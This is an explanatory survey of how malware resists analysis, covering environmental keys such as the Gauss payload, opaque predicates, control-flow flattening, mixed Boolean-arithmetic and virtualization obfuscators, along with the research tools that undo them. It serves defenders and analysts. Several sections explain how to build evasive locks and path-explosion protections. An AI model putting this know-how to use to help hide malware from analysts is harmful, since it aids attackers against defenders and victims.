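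These explanations are plausible, but the study measured what malware did, not why. The virtual-machine checks may also have stopped working as defenders removed the obvious traces, which would fit what Sui and colleagues found in their seven sandboxes. Both could be true, since malware writers would have little reason to keep a check that loses them victims and no longer detects sandboxes.

This change mostly helps analysts. The two most common debugger checks are easy to defeat, and they are less likely to detect a sandbox that doesn't use a debugger. Maffia and colleagues say that virtual-machine checks are becoming too rare to be worth countering. That may be true of ordinary malware, but an analyst studying an important sample would still want to rule them out.

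Defenders can also exploit a check directly. *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) evaluates a countermeasure that makes ordinary computers look like analysis machines, so that evasive malware stops itself. Like Pepper, it alters the results that Windows returns to programs, but for the opposite purpose. It is meant to slow the spread of an infection, not to replace antivirus software, and it does nothing against malware that makes no checks. It also becomes less useful as malware authors stop avoiding virtual machines.

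## Can malware lock its code so that no analyst can recover it?

The packed date program has to run on any computer, so its file contains everything needed to unpack it, including the key, 5a. A stronger cipher would also need its key in the file. Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* that analysts can in principle undo most of the encryption in malware because the decryption routine and the key come with the program. *Malicious cryptography techniques for unreversable (malicious or not) binaries* (2010) concludes that an author who wants real secrecy needs a key from outside the file.

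Malware can lock its code so that analysts can't recover it, and at least one such lock has remained unbroken since 2012. But the locked code can't run where the key is missing, which is a serious drawback for malware meant to spread widely.

### A lock on the date program

In the original date program, an analyst can find 1 March 2027 in the code and read what happens on that day. The author can hide both with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length and is extremely hard to reverse. The program stores the hash of the date instead of the date itself. The author also encrypts the branch that prints "Today is the day.", using a key derived from the date:

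```
if hash(today) equals the stored hash:
    key = hash(today combined with a stored random number)
    decrypt the hidden branch with key, then run it
otherwise:
    print "Not today."
```

The analyst can see the stored hash, but the random number makes the key different from it. The program still behaves on 1 March 2027 as it always did, but the file no longer contains the date, the key or a readable copy of the branch.

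The analyst can still guess. The program calls a function that returns the date, so the secret must be a date, and the analyst can copy the hash function and test every one. The longest this can take is the number of possible values multiplied by the time per guess. In 2012 Jens Steube, the author of the password-cracking tool hashcat, released a program that made 489,000 guesses a second on one graphics card, according to Securelist's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker*. At that speed, the search would take this long:

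| Possible secrets | Number | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Dates from 2000 to 2099 | 36,525 | less than 0.1 seconds |
| 32-bit numbers | 4.3 billion | 2.4 hours |
| Ten lower-case letters | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years |
| Ten letters of either case, or digits | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 54,000 years |

A slower hash function wouldn't protect the date program. Even if each guess took a full second, testing a century of dates would take only about ten hours. The longer searches are easy to divide among many cards, so a thousand cards could try every string of ten lower-case letters in a little over three days.

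### Keys from the surroundings

In *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, Riordan and Schneier (1998) introduced the idea of taking a key from a program's surroundings. They were mostly interested in legitimate programs that travel between computers and need to keep secrets from the computers they visit. One of their example programs searches a patent database for "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. It hashes every sequence of five words and compares the result with a stored hash. The matching words also supply the key that decrypts the program's instructions.

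They saw that a virus could do the same. Its author could encrypt its instructions with a key derived from the name of a computer inside one company's network. The virus would look up the names of the machines around it and try each name. An analyst who didn't suspect that company would learn only that the virus was looking for a name.

Computer names are often easy to guess, so Riordan and Schneier suggested combining several. Suppose the key depends on three names and the target network has 500 machines. The virus then has 125 million combinations to try, which would take about four minutes at the graphics card's speed. An analyst choosing from 100 million possible names would have 10²⁴ combinations to try, which would take about 65 billion years at the same speed.

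An analyst can guess a date much more easily, so Riordan and Schneier used an outside server to lock code to a date. In one scheme, the server publishes an encryption key for each future day but releases the matching decryption key only when that day arrives. An analyst who guessed the date program's trigger date would still have to wait for it. On 1 March 2027, however, the analyst could collect the key as easily as the program could, and the server's operator could hand it over earlier.

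### Multi-path exploration and hidden triggers

*Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) showed how a compiler could automatically add environmental keys, which malware authors previously had to design into a program by hand. The researchers' tool reads a program's source code, finds conditions that compare an input with a fixed value, and locks the code behind them as in the date program.

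They wanted to show that this would defeat the new tools for finding hidden behaviour, including the multi-path exploration of Moser and colleagues. When a program reaches a branch that depends on an input, a multi-path tool saves the program's state and follows one path. It later restores that state, changes the input in memory and any values calculated from it to fit the other path, and follows that path. In the original date program, the tool would change today's date to 20270301 and reach the hidden message. In the locked version, it would have to work out the date from its hash, which its equation solver can't do.

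A cruder tool can force the program down the other path without finding the right input, but the locked program would then decrypt the branch with the wrong date, get meaningless bytes and probably crash. Crandall and colleagues' trigger-search tool varies the clock to find conditions that depend on time. It might reveal that the locked program checks the date, but an analyst would still have to guess which date decrypts the branch.

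Even without a lock, analysts can get past a condition more easily than they can explain it. Automatically producing short, readable descriptions of what an evasive sample checks for is still future research, according to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025).

Sharif and colleagues tested their tool on seven malicious Linux programs with 92 triggers, most of them commands from an attacker, and counted 87 as successfully hidden. That count is generous. In 28 cases the secret was an integer, and trying every 32-bit integer takes 2.4 hours at the speed in the table. The other 59 secrets were text, and the researchers rated all text as strong protection. But one was "satori", and trying every string of up to six lower-case letters would take about 11 minutes. A malware author who knew about the tool could choose better secrets.

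The tool also can't lock a condition such as "after 15 August", which the Blaster worm used, because hashing doesn't preserve the order of dates. An author could list individual dates instead, but the analyst could guess those too.

### The Gauss payload

Gauss, spyware that Kaspersky Lab attributed to a government, is the best-known case of a lock that worked. Kaspersky Lab (2012) recorded more than 2,500 infections in under three months, most of them in the Middle East. Its researchers could see that Gauss stole browser passwords, bank credentials and details of the infected machines, but they couldn't read the encrypted payload on the USB sticks it infected.

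Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how the lock works. On each computer, Gauss lists the folders where Windows looks for programs. It adds any folder in Program Files whose name starts with a character numbered above "z", such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~". Gauss then takes every pair from the list, adds stored random bytes and hashes the result 10,000 times. If the final hash matches a stored value, Gauss repeats the process on the same pair with different random bytes to make the key.

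This is quick on a victim's computer. A list of 50 folders gives at most 2,500 pairs, which an ordinary processor of the time could test in a fraction of a second. Kaspersky's researchers didn't have the list, so they tried millions of combinations of known names. In August 2012 they published the details and asked for help. Guessing the key itself was hopeless because it was 128 bits long, according to Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012).

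Steube's cracking program, written for this lock, made much larger searches possible. A million candidates for each folder make a trillion pairs, which one card could test in 24 days. But it is hard to know which names to include. If one of the folders belongs to software written for a single organisation, its name may not appear on any list that analysts have.

In the more than 14 years up to December 2026, nobody has publicly reported decrypting the payload, though somebody may have done so privately. Securelist's appeal was still online in September without a solution. Securelist pointed out that the payload is large enough to contain an attack on industrial equipment, like the one in the Stuxnet worm, but its size is weak evidence of what it does.

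### Finding the key outside the file

Riordan and Schneier acknowledged that anyone who has both the program and the right environment can learn everything. An analyst often needs a victim's help to get that environment. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists malware with keys tied to a particular user account, disk or computer name. If the victim provides a full copy of the infected computer's disk, the analyst may find the value needed for the key there.

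Some of these values are also easy to guess. PowerPunch, for example, can make a key from the serial number of a disk volume. On Windows that number has only 32 bits, so an analyst who can recognise a correct decryption could try every possible value in hours.

Malware can also lock itself after it arrives. In *Impeding Automated Malware Analysis with Environment-sensitive Malware*, Song, Royal and Lee developed two techniques that make a sample depend on unique properties of the first computer it infects. The malware's author doesn't have to choose victims in advance, and a copy taken from an infected computer won't run properly in a laboratory. But the program must arrive in a form that works on a new computer, so an analyst who catches it before it locks can let it lock itself to a laboratory machine.

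In other cases the key comes from the attacker. If a command sent over the network unlocks the code, a recording of the victim's traffic may contain the command, so Sharif and colleagues recommended collecting a sample's communications along with the file. 8com, a German security company, describes an attack in which a supposed job applicant phones the victim and gives them a password that decrypts the next stage of the malware. The password would not be in recorded network traffic or in a copy of the disk from before the call, so the analyst may have to rely on the victim's memory.

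### Payloads that stay on a server

An attacker can also leave the harmful code out of the file. Rogue Authority's *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026) describes a tiny program, disguised as a document, that fetches a command from a server and runs it out of sight. The server's address is scrambled with a key that the program receives only at launch. An analyst with the whole kit can recover the address, but not the commands that the server sent to earlier victims.

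MITRE ATT&CK notes that attackers may have a server check what software a visitor's computer reports using and send malware only to computers they can exploit. An analyst can imitate one of these computers, but the server can still send nothing, or send something harmless.

This can protect a payload better than encryption does, because the analyst has no encrypted copy to save and unlock later with better tools or a lucky guess. As with server-side polymorphism, though, defenders can block the server. A locked payload needs no connection, so it suits malware that travels on USB sticks, as Gauss did.

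### The price in victims

The more computers a lock opens on, the easier it is for an analyst to open. If it opens on one computer in a thousand, the malware author loses 99.9% of possible victims, and an analyst who can imitate typical computers needs about a thousand attempts on average. If it opens on half of all computers, two attempts are usually enough.

TCLBANKER, a Brazilian banking trojan from 2026, is near the weak end of this range. According to Hive Pro's *TCLBanker*, it derives its key from signs of analysis, the computer's resources and whether the language is set to Brazilian Portuguese. The language check excludes few potential victims, since the malware steals from customers of Brazilian financial companies anyway. But anyone whose computer passes for a Brazilian user's can open the lock, and Elastic Security Labs' *TCLBANKER* describes both modules behind it. Elastic's researchers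 told The Hacker News (2026) that this kind of lock, once typical of more sophisticated attackers, now appears in ordinary criminal malware. If TCLBANKER is typical, the locks that spread to such malware will be ones analysts can open.

Most people benefit when a lock opens only on the attacker's intended targets. MITRE ATT&CK advises against trying to prevent environmental keying, partly because it may protect computers the attacker didn't mean to harm.

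### What cryptographic theory allows

All these locks depend on a secret outside the file. Malware authors would prefer a program that runs everywhere but is too scrambled for anyone to understand. Cryptographers have studied a strong version of this, called virtual black-box obfuscation, in which you can learn nothing from the code that you couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of your choice.

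In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method can lock the code of every program in this way. Their proof uses a program with two secret numbers, *a* and *b*. If you enter *a*, it returns *b*. If you enter another program, it runs that program on *a* and reveals a further secret if the answer is *b*. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can get that secret by entering the program into itself, whereas someone who can only enter inputs would have to guess *a*.

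Like Cohen's proof about virus detectors, this result rules out a universal method, but hiding a particular program may still be possible. Malware is rarely built like Barak and colleagues' example. Cryptographers also know how to hide some simple kinds of program, including one that only checks a password, as long as the password is hard to guess.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal that turned out to be achievable. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from standard assumptions, meaning that it is secure if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their construction was not a practical tool for protecting software.

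Even a fast version would not hide what most defenders need to know, because the obfuscated program still has to do the same things. Asghar and colleagues prove that if a practical number of test inputs is enough to distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones, obfuscation that preserves behaviour can't defeat every useful detector. A detector can record how known programs respond to those inputs and later recognise them by their responses.

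The proof doesn't cover malware that does harm only after receiving a secret input, since the tests would almost never include that input. Asghar and colleagues conclude that schemes that are hard to undo must rely on some form of environmental key, though they can combine it with cryptographic obfuscation. Even perfect obfuscation would do very little to protect the date program, because an analyst could set the clock to each of the 36,525 dates in turn and see which one produces the other message.

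## How well does scrambled control flow resist automated analysis?

The obfuscators malware authors use offer no cryptographic guarantee. They leave the whole program in the file and rearrange it to make it harder for people and tools to follow the order in which it runs. Automated tools have undone much of this scrambling in the malware researchers have tested them on. In 2019 researchers published a low-overhead protection that stops such tools, but the malware in the main studies relied on much weaker protections.

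### Scrambling the date program

An analyst usually wants a control-flow graph, which shows each basic block as a box and each possible jump as an arrow. The date program's graph has four boxes. The first gets the date and compares it, the next two each print a message, and the last ends the program.

An opaque predicate adds false arrows to the graph. It is a branch condition whose outcome the author knows in advance but a reader finds hard to determine. For example, multiplying a whole number by the next one always gives an even result, so the author can add this test:

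```
if today × (today + 1) is even:
    compare the dates as before
otherwise:
    run some irrelevant code
```

The irrelevant code never runs, but a reader who doesn't notice the trick may study hundreds of boxes of it.

Control-flow flattening removes the graph's shape. The author puts every block inside a loop, and a number determines which block runs next:

```
next = 1
repeat:
    if next is 1: get the date
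                  next = 2 if it is 1 March 2027, otherwise 3
    if next is 2: print "Today is the day."; next = 4
    if next is 3: print "Not today."; next = 4
    if next is 4: stop
```

In a flattened program, a loop chooses which block of code runs next, and the reader has to track the number that controls this choice to find the blocks' order. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) points out that adding opaque predicates to a flattened program makes it much more complex than either method alone does.

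Mixed Boolean-arithmetic disguises calculations. It combines ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits, as in this identity from Trail of Bits' *Simplifying MBA obfuscation with CoBRA* (2026):

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y)

XOR adds each column of binary digits without carrying, AND marks the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves the carries one column to the left. For 5 and 3, the sum is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. In the date program, the author could replace the comparison with a test of whether (today OR 20270301) − (today AND 20270301) is zero, which is true only if the two numbers are equal. Repeating such substitutions can turn a short calculation into a very long one.

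Finally, an author can make the disassembler misread the instructions. Suppose the author puts two junk bytes, 0a and 05, just before the code that prints "Not today." and adjusts the jumps so that the program always skips them:

```
Actual code                              Linear sweep
0a 05            (never runs)            0a 05 bf 16 20 40   or   al, [...]
bf 16 20 40 00   mov   edi, 0x402016     00 e8               add  al, ch
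e8 d6 fe ff ff   call  puts              d6                  (invalid)
```

A linear sweep reads the junk and the next four bytes as one instruction, so the call that prints the message disappears from the listing. Recursive descent avoids this mistake because it follows the jumps. To mislead recursive descent as well, an obfuscator by Linn and Debray sends every call through a single "branch function". This function works out the real destination and changes the return address so that the program skips more junk and resumes a few bytes later than a disassembler expects.

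### Recovering the instructions

Kruegel, Robertson and colleagues tried to recover the code of eight ordinary programs that Linn and Debray's obfuscator had processed (*Static Disassembly of Obfuscated Binaries*, 2004). Their disassembler looks for byte patterns that usually begin functions, then decodes each function from every possible address. Many of the resulting instructions overlap, and at most one of each overlapping pair can be real. The tool discards instructions that lead to impossible jumps or have few connections to the rest of the function. It fills the remaining gaps with the instruction sequences most typical of normal programs.

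| Disassembler | Instructions recovered |
|---|---|
| IDA Pro, a leading commercial tool | 34.6% |
| objdump, which uses linear sweep | 60.9% |
| Linn and Debray's own test tool | 75.2% |
| Kruegel and colleagues, general method | 90.1% |
| Kruegel and colleagues, adapted to this obfuscator | 96.9% |

The adapted version simulates the branch function to find out how many junk bytes to skip. Both versions were fast, and the largest program they processed, with more than 400,000 instructions, took 38 seconds.

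The method assumes that both outcomes of a conditional jump are possible. An opaque predicate breaks this assumption because it always has the same outcome, so the malware author can put junk on the side that never runs. Kruegel and colleagues expected such countermeasures but thought that the contest usually favours the analyst. The analyst can tailor a tool to a known obfuscator and doesn't have to keep the program small and fast.

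### Numbers hidden in logic problems

Some detectors look for what code does instead of matching its bytes. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tried to defeat them with opaque constants. An opaque constant is a piece of code that always produces the same number, such as the destination of a jump, but the number is hard to work out without running the code.

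The simpler version mixes random bits into the calculation and cancels their effect at the end. The stronger version uses 3SAT, an NP-complete form of the satisfiability problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₄ or not x₇", and a setting of the variables satisfies the formula only if it makes every clause true. The obfuscator chooses a formula that no setting satisfies. When the program runs, it tests the formula on a random setting, gets "false" and uses the result as one bit of the hidden number. To be certain of that bit, a static tool has to prove that no setting satisfies the formula.

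The researchers obfuscated two variants of the MyDoom worm and one of Klez. One detector looked for code that finds the program's own file name and then copies that file. It recognized all three originals and none of the obfuscated versions. Of four commercial scanners, two missed all the obfuscated worms. The other two missed one each and caught the rest because their signatures included bytes from the data section, which the obfuscator had not changed.

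The simpler opaque constants were enough to stop the detectors of the time. They made programs' code 237% larger on average, while large 3SAT formulas sometimes made it 30 times larger. Programs that did a lot of calculation took about 50% longer to run, but this matters little to attackers because their malware runs on other people's computers.

But both versions fail against an analyst who runs the program, because the program then calculates the hidden numbers. An analyst can also try a 3SAT formula on a few random settings and guess that it is always false. Moser and colleagues suggested preventing such guesses by adding some formulas that have a solution and having the program supply it. Even so, they concluded that dynamic analysis was the way to counter their own obfuscator.

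### Formulas that are hard to disprove but easy to recognize

Many 3SAT formulas are easy to solve, but Sheridan and Sherr's *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis* describes how to generate hard ones. For *n* variables, the method generates 6*n* clauses. Each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, and each variable has an even chance of being negated.

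A random setting makes a clause false only if all three of its parts are false, which has a probability of 1/8. The program enters a supposedly dead branch when the setting makes all 6*n* clauses true, which therefore has a probability of (7/8)^(6*n*). That is about one in nine million for *n* = 20 and one in 250 quadrillion for *n* = 50.

Proving that the branch is dead is much harder than creating a dead branch. A theorem by Chvátal and Szemerédi implies that, for almost all formulas of this kind, the length of a proof by resolution (a standard way of combining clauses until they contradict each other) grows exponentially with *n*. Small formulas are still easy to solve. With 20 variables, a computer can try all of the roughly one million settings almost immediately. Sheridan and Sherr consistently solved formulas with fewer than 58 variables in under a minute on eight processors. But the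 program's author can choose a larger *n*, and the program's size and running time grow only in proportion to *n*.

Sheridan and Sherr then showed how to defeat their own predicates without proving that the formulas have no solution. Their attack checks whether a branch condition is a 3SAT formula with at least six clauses per variable, and whether its variables appear about equally often. If so, it deletes the branch, since random formulas with that many clauses per variable almost never have a solution.

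They calculated the attack's success instead of measuring it on obfuscated programs. If a predicate made with the recipe passes the frequency check, the attack always finds it. The chance of deleting a branch whose formula has a solution is below 5.33 in a million, assuming that such formulas are also random and have at most 4.51 clauses per variable. They did test the frequency check, which could tell uniform distributions from uneven ones with as few as ten variables.

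A malware author could try to mislead the attack with dense formulas that have a planted solution. According to Sheridan and Sherr, planting a solution skews the formula, and known algorithms usually solve such formulas quickly. They conjecture that every way of generating opaque predicates has some similar regularity. Their attack does show that a long proof protects a branch only if the analyst requires a proof.

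### Solving for the inputs

Symbolic execution can handle opaque predicates that nobody has seen before. It runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs and solves for the inputs that reach each path. In the date program, the date might be represented by an unknown, D. At the comparison, the tool records D = 20270301 for one path and D ≠ 20270301 for the other. A constraint solver then finds a value that satisfies each condition or reports that none exists. For the first path, it returns 1 March 2027. At the opaque predicate above, the solver reports that no D makes D × (D + 1) odd, so the branch that requires an odd result is dead.

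*LOOP* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2015) used this method to check the branches a program takes during a recorded run. The tool recognizes conditions that are always true and conditions that are true only because of an earlier check. For example, x² − 4x + 3 is always positive if the program has already checked that x is greater than 3. The solver took 0.008 seconds to confirm that 7y² − 1 never equals x², and about 23 seconds for a harder formula involving division by 81.

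The researchers tried LOOP on 15 malware samples for which they had source code or detailed reports. It found opaque predicates in 12, missed none, and raised 14 false alarms in total. The analysis took between three seconds and about four minutes per sample. The researchers chose the samples partly for the range of obfuscation they contained, so 12 out of 15 is not an estimate of how common opaque predicates are.

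LOOP can't check code that didn't run, and it doesn't handle floating-point arithmetic. It also has trouble with loops based on the 3x + 1 conjecture, which predicts that a certain calculation always ends at 1 but had no known proof at the time. LOOP also raised false alarms in seven of ten ordinary Linux utilities, none of which contained opaque predicates.

Long runs are also hard to analyze because the formula for a whole path keeps growing. *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes* (David, Bardin and Marion, 2016) avoids this by working backwards from each branch and considering only the last *k* instructions. If those show that the condition can't be true, the tool marks the branch as dead. On a recording of 115,000 instructions, ordinary symbolic execution took almost 18 hours to check every branch, while the backward method took just over four minutes with *k* = 20.

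In a test with known answers, the backward method found all 5,556 opaque predicates with *k* = 16. It also wrongly flagged 372 of 5,183 genuine conditions, about 7%, as opaque. These false positives can be worse than misses, since an analyst who deletes a live branch may delete the behaviour they were looking for.

David and colleagues also outline how to undo flattening. In the flattened date program, a solver can prove that `next` is always 4 after the program prints "Not today." The tool can then draw an arrow from the box that prints this message straight to the end. Once it has done this for every box, the loop is no longer needed.

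The hardest real test was X-Tunnel, a program used by APT28, a hacking group that researchers have linked to Russian intelligence. David and colleagues had one plain version and two obfuscated ones. In the larger obfuscated version, they checked 34,505 conditional jumps and reconstructed the predicates in an hour and 46 minutes. They classified about 44% of the instructions as dead or used only to calculate opaque predicates. That left about 279,000 instructions, compared with 232,000 in the plain version.

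The method still missed an opaque predicate at about 3% of the jumps and wrongly reported one at almost 9%. But the researchers could identify most of these errors because both obfuscated versions used only two predicate formulas, one of which was 7y² − 1 ≠ x². An analyst would next ask whether the obfuscated versions could do anything new, but the researchers left that question for later.

### Too many paths to explore

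According to *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025), constraint solvers struggle with complex arithmetic and operating system interactions. Yet standard obfuscation often slows symbolic execution only moderately. In *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free*, Ollivier, Bardin and colleagues (2019) found that flattening and disguised arithmetic made it at most ten times slower on a set of small programs. They chose to overwhelm symbolic execution with too many paths to explore instead of difficult formulas.

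One method adds a loop that repeats as many times as the value of one input byte. The loop rebuilds that value by counting, and the program uses the result later, so a tool can't simply delete the loop. A byte has 256 possible values, and each makes the loop repeat a different number of times, so one loop creates 256 paths. Five loops that depend on five different bytes create 256⁵ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. A normal run follows only one of these paths, so the program hardly slows down.

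The symbolic execution tool KLEE explored every path of 46 small unprotected programs in 2.3 seconds on average, and of seven larger ones in eight seconds. After five loops were added, it finished none of the small programs within three hours and none of the larger ones within 24 hours. The loops slowed the small programs by only 30% on average and the larger ones by only 10%. KLEE had the source code, which a malware analyst wouldn't have.

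This protection is much weaker against a person. If the author added such loops to the date program, its comparison with 1 March 2027 would still be in the listing, and a reader could see that the loops only copy a number by counting. Ollivier and colleagues added a private instruction set to hide their test programs from human readers as well. An optimizing compiler also removed the simplest version of the loop, but not a slightly altered one.

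Analysts don't always need to explore every path. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* describes Malverse, a tool that estimates which paths are likely to be malicious and explores those first. This could help with a program that has too many paths, as long as the estimate doesn't lead the tool into the loops.

### Simplifying disguised arithmetic

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic targets the solvers that symbolic execution relies on. Feng, Ming and colleagues explain that many of these solvers turn a question into a satisfiability problem and search for an answer with heuristics, so a well-chosen identity can stall them. Other mathematical software has trouble too. Trail of Bits points out that the identities depend on both arithmetic and bit operations, but algebra programs handle only the arithmetic and logic simplifiers handle only the bit operations.

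Specialized simplifiers handle some of these expressions well. The easiest are linear expressions, which are sums of bitwise operations, each multiplied by a constant. With two variables, the values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) determine such an expression. For (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y), these values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the same as for x + y, so a tool can replace the longer expression with x + y. *Efficient Deobfuscation of Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2022) presents a simplifier for this class, and *Simplification of General Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2023) extends the work to nonlinear expressions, such as those that multiply variables.

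Another approach ignores how the disguised expression is written. The tool feeds numbers into the expression, records the results, and searches for a short formula that gives the same results. Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic*, used graphics processors to try huge numbers of formulas in order of size. Their tool solved 90% of an older set of problems in under a second each, so they generated 2,340 harder ones. With a limit of 60 seconds, it solved 1,249 of these. It solved nearly all the problems whose shortest known formula had at most 11 variables and operators, and none where that formula had more than 16.

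This limit applies to the size of the hidden formula, however long the disguised version is. The formula x + y has a size of three (two variables and one operator), so a page of substitutions around it makes this kind of search no harder. To stop the search, an author has to hide a calculation that was complicated before it was disguised.

A formula can also match every example and still be wrong. Bathie and colleagues used 16 random inputs per problem, which is enough to rule out almost all wrong formulas for random expressions, but not for an expression that behaves differently only when its input is the date 20270301. The chance that 16 random 32-bit numbers include that date is about one in 270 million, so the tool would probably return a formula without the trigger.

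New tools for both disguising and simplifying expressions were still appearing in 2026. *Scrambler* (2026) presented a new generator of disguised expressions in March, and Trail of Bits released its simplifier, CoBRA, in April. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) argues that simplifying such expressions in bulk still takes substantial computing time and manual work.

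### How much did hard problems protect real malware?

Worst-case hardness gave very little protection in the malware these researchers examined. Moser and colleagues wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet encountered techniques like theirs in the wild. The predicates LOOP found years later were mostly of the simplest kind, and one relied only on certain memory addresses being even. X-Tunnel came from a well-resourced group, but a solver can settle the formula it used in milliseconds.

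David and colleagues suggest that malware authors might avoid harder predicates because they make malware more complicated and laborious to design, and because unusual code can itself become a signature. When a solver runs out of time on a predicate, the analyst also learns where to look. Once a person has worked out the pattern by hand, a simple search can find every other copy.

However, the evidence comes from very few samples, and the way researchers chose them favours the analyst. To count LOOP's mistakes, Ming and colleagues needed malware that somebody had already explained, which excluded any sample that nobody had managed to explain.

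## Can code compiled for a private virtual machine be read back?

Virtualization obfuscation replaces a program's code with a translation in a made-up instruction set and adds an interpreter to run it. VMProtect and Themida, two of the most widely used commercial products that do this, also offer packing and other protections.

Analysts can now read back much of the code compiled for private virtual machines. In 2026, an automated tool recovered the control flow of nearly all of more than 1,000 protected test programs, although it often took hours on a single function. There is little evidence on how often malware uses virtualization, but some malware authors buy products that offer it and leave the feature switched off.

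### The date program in bytecode

Suppose a protector translates the line `if (today == anniversary)` into four instructions that it has invented for this one file:

```
Position   Bytes            Meaning
0          17 02            push the value in slot 2 (today's date)
2          4c 87 16 6f 5b   push 20270301 (stored XORed with 5a)
7          a3               replace the top two values with 1 if equal, else 0
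8          08 1e            go to position 1e if the top value is 0
```

To "push" a value is to put it on top of a stack. Programmers call these bytes bytecode. No processor understands them, so the protected file also contains an interpreter, which works roughly like this:

```
position = 0
repeat:
    if the byte at position is 17: push a stored value
    if it is 4c: decode the next four bytes and push the result
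    if it is a3: compare the top two values and push 1 or 0
    if it is 08: jump to a new position if the top value is 0
    unless it jumped, move position to the next instruction
```

The code that carries out one kind of instruction is called a handler, and `position` is the virtual program counter. The loop looks like the one in a flattened program, but a flattened program still contains its original blocks, while these handlers could belong to any program. Only the order of the bytecode makes this the date program, and a disassembler treats the bytecode as data.

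Real products need more steps. In *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (2009), Rolles gives an example in which one processor instruction becomes six virtual ones. The version of VMProtect he studied had no AND, OR or XOR instruction and built them from a single operation, NOR. Protectors also change what each byte value means from file to file. Many have replaced the central loop, which is easy to recognize, with threaded code, in which each handler finds the next one and jumps to it.

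The interpreter only reads the bytecode, so the original code never reappears in memory, and a generic unpacker's dump contains just the interpreter and its data. The program's behavior is still visible when it runs, so running it with the clock set to 1 March 2027 reveals the hidden message.

### Working out the interpreter by hand

Rolles's approach was to write a compiler that translates the invented language back into machine code. A skilled person first works out which operations VMProtect's interpreter supports. They only have to do this once per product, because the languages in different files all come from the same template. For each new file, a tool identifies the handlers and generates a disassembler for that file's bytecode. Other tools then translate the bytecode into a simpler notation, shorten it with standard compiler optimizations, and turn it into ordinary machine code.

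In one of his examples, 16 lines of pushing, popping and adding shrank to a single subtraction. A longer block came out almost identical to the original code.

The method assumes a tool can recognize the handlers in a new file. This was easy in the VMProtect samples Rolles had, because the product only inserted junk between a handler's real instructions, so a text search could still find those instructions in order. IDontCode and naci (2026), who have tried matching handlers, advise against it in *Static Devirtualization of Themida*, warning that any small change by the vendor can silently break the tool for a whole range of versions.

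### Learning from recorded runs

*Automatic reverse engineering of malware emulators* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2009) describes Rotalumé, a tool that automates the work Rolles did by hand. Rotalumé records every instruction the processor executes while the protected program runs. It then traces how data moves through the recording to find the bytecode and work out what each virtual instruction does. It accurately recovered the instruction sets in tests on programs protected with VMProtect and Code Virtualizer, which shares its virtual machines with Themida.

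A recording of a single run covers only one path, so Rotalumé could miss whatever the date program does only on 1 March 2027. Li, Jia and colleagues add in *Chosen-Instruction Attack Against Commercial Code Virtualization Obfuscators* (2022) that many tools depend on finding the interpreter's central loop. Threaded code has no such loop, and some protectors insert fake ones.

In 2015, Yadegari and colleagues built a tool that works without locating the interpreter. It follows the program's input through a recorded run, keeps the instructions that carry the input's influence to the output, and simplifies them. This assumes that the simplification rules never delete anything important. To see other paths, the tool uses symbolic execution to find inputs that lead to them, then records more runs. Salwan and colleagues took a similar approach in 2018 and recompiled the result into a working program.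 According to *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026), the 2018 method supports protected code with at most one or two branches.

Solving for inputs can fail even without virtualization. Sudhir and colleagues wrote a small program that prints "Correct!" only if a simple hash of the input number matches a stored value. On the unprotected version, a solver found no matching input in three hours. A tool that needs such an input to record the "Correct!" path would miss that path.

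Syntia, from 2017, looks for a short formula that matches a handler's inputs and outputs, as some tools do for disguised arithmetic. It ignores the instructions inside the handler, so junk instructions make no difference. But an analyst first has to cut the handler out of a long recording of the program's execution, and then choose the right formula from several candidates.

### Testing the protector with chosen instructions

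An analyst who can get a copy of the protector can start with their own programs instead of malware. Li and colleagues fed commercial protectors tiny programs, each containing one instruction they wanted to study, and compared the originals with the protected versions. They call this a chosen-instruction attack, after the cryptographic attack in which someone chooses messages and studies their encrypted forms.

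Under one Code Virtualizer setting, running a single protected instruction took an average of 172,663 processor instructions. To find the relevant part, the researchers surrounded the protected instruction with "anchors", instructions that the protector can't translate and so leaves unchanged. This cut the recording of executed instructions to 23,421, and simplification reduced it to 46. A solver then checked that those 46 did the same thing as the original instruction.

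This method yielded 1,915 translation rules from several versions and settings of four products. The rules cover arithmetic, logic and similar operations, but not jumps. They should stay useful for some time, because newer versions of VMProtect, Themida and Code Virtualizer reused the rules of older ones.

Li and colleagues also used their one-instruction programs to test earlier tools, including VMHunt (2018), which looks for the places where a program saves its registers before entering the interpreter and restores them afterwards. The table shows how often each tool fully recovered the original instruction.

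| Tool | VMProtect 3.5 | Code Virtualizer 2.2.2, weakest virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yadegari and colleagues' tool | 52 of 237 | 13 of 138 |
| Syntia, with anchors | 4 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| VMHunt | None | 14 of 138 |
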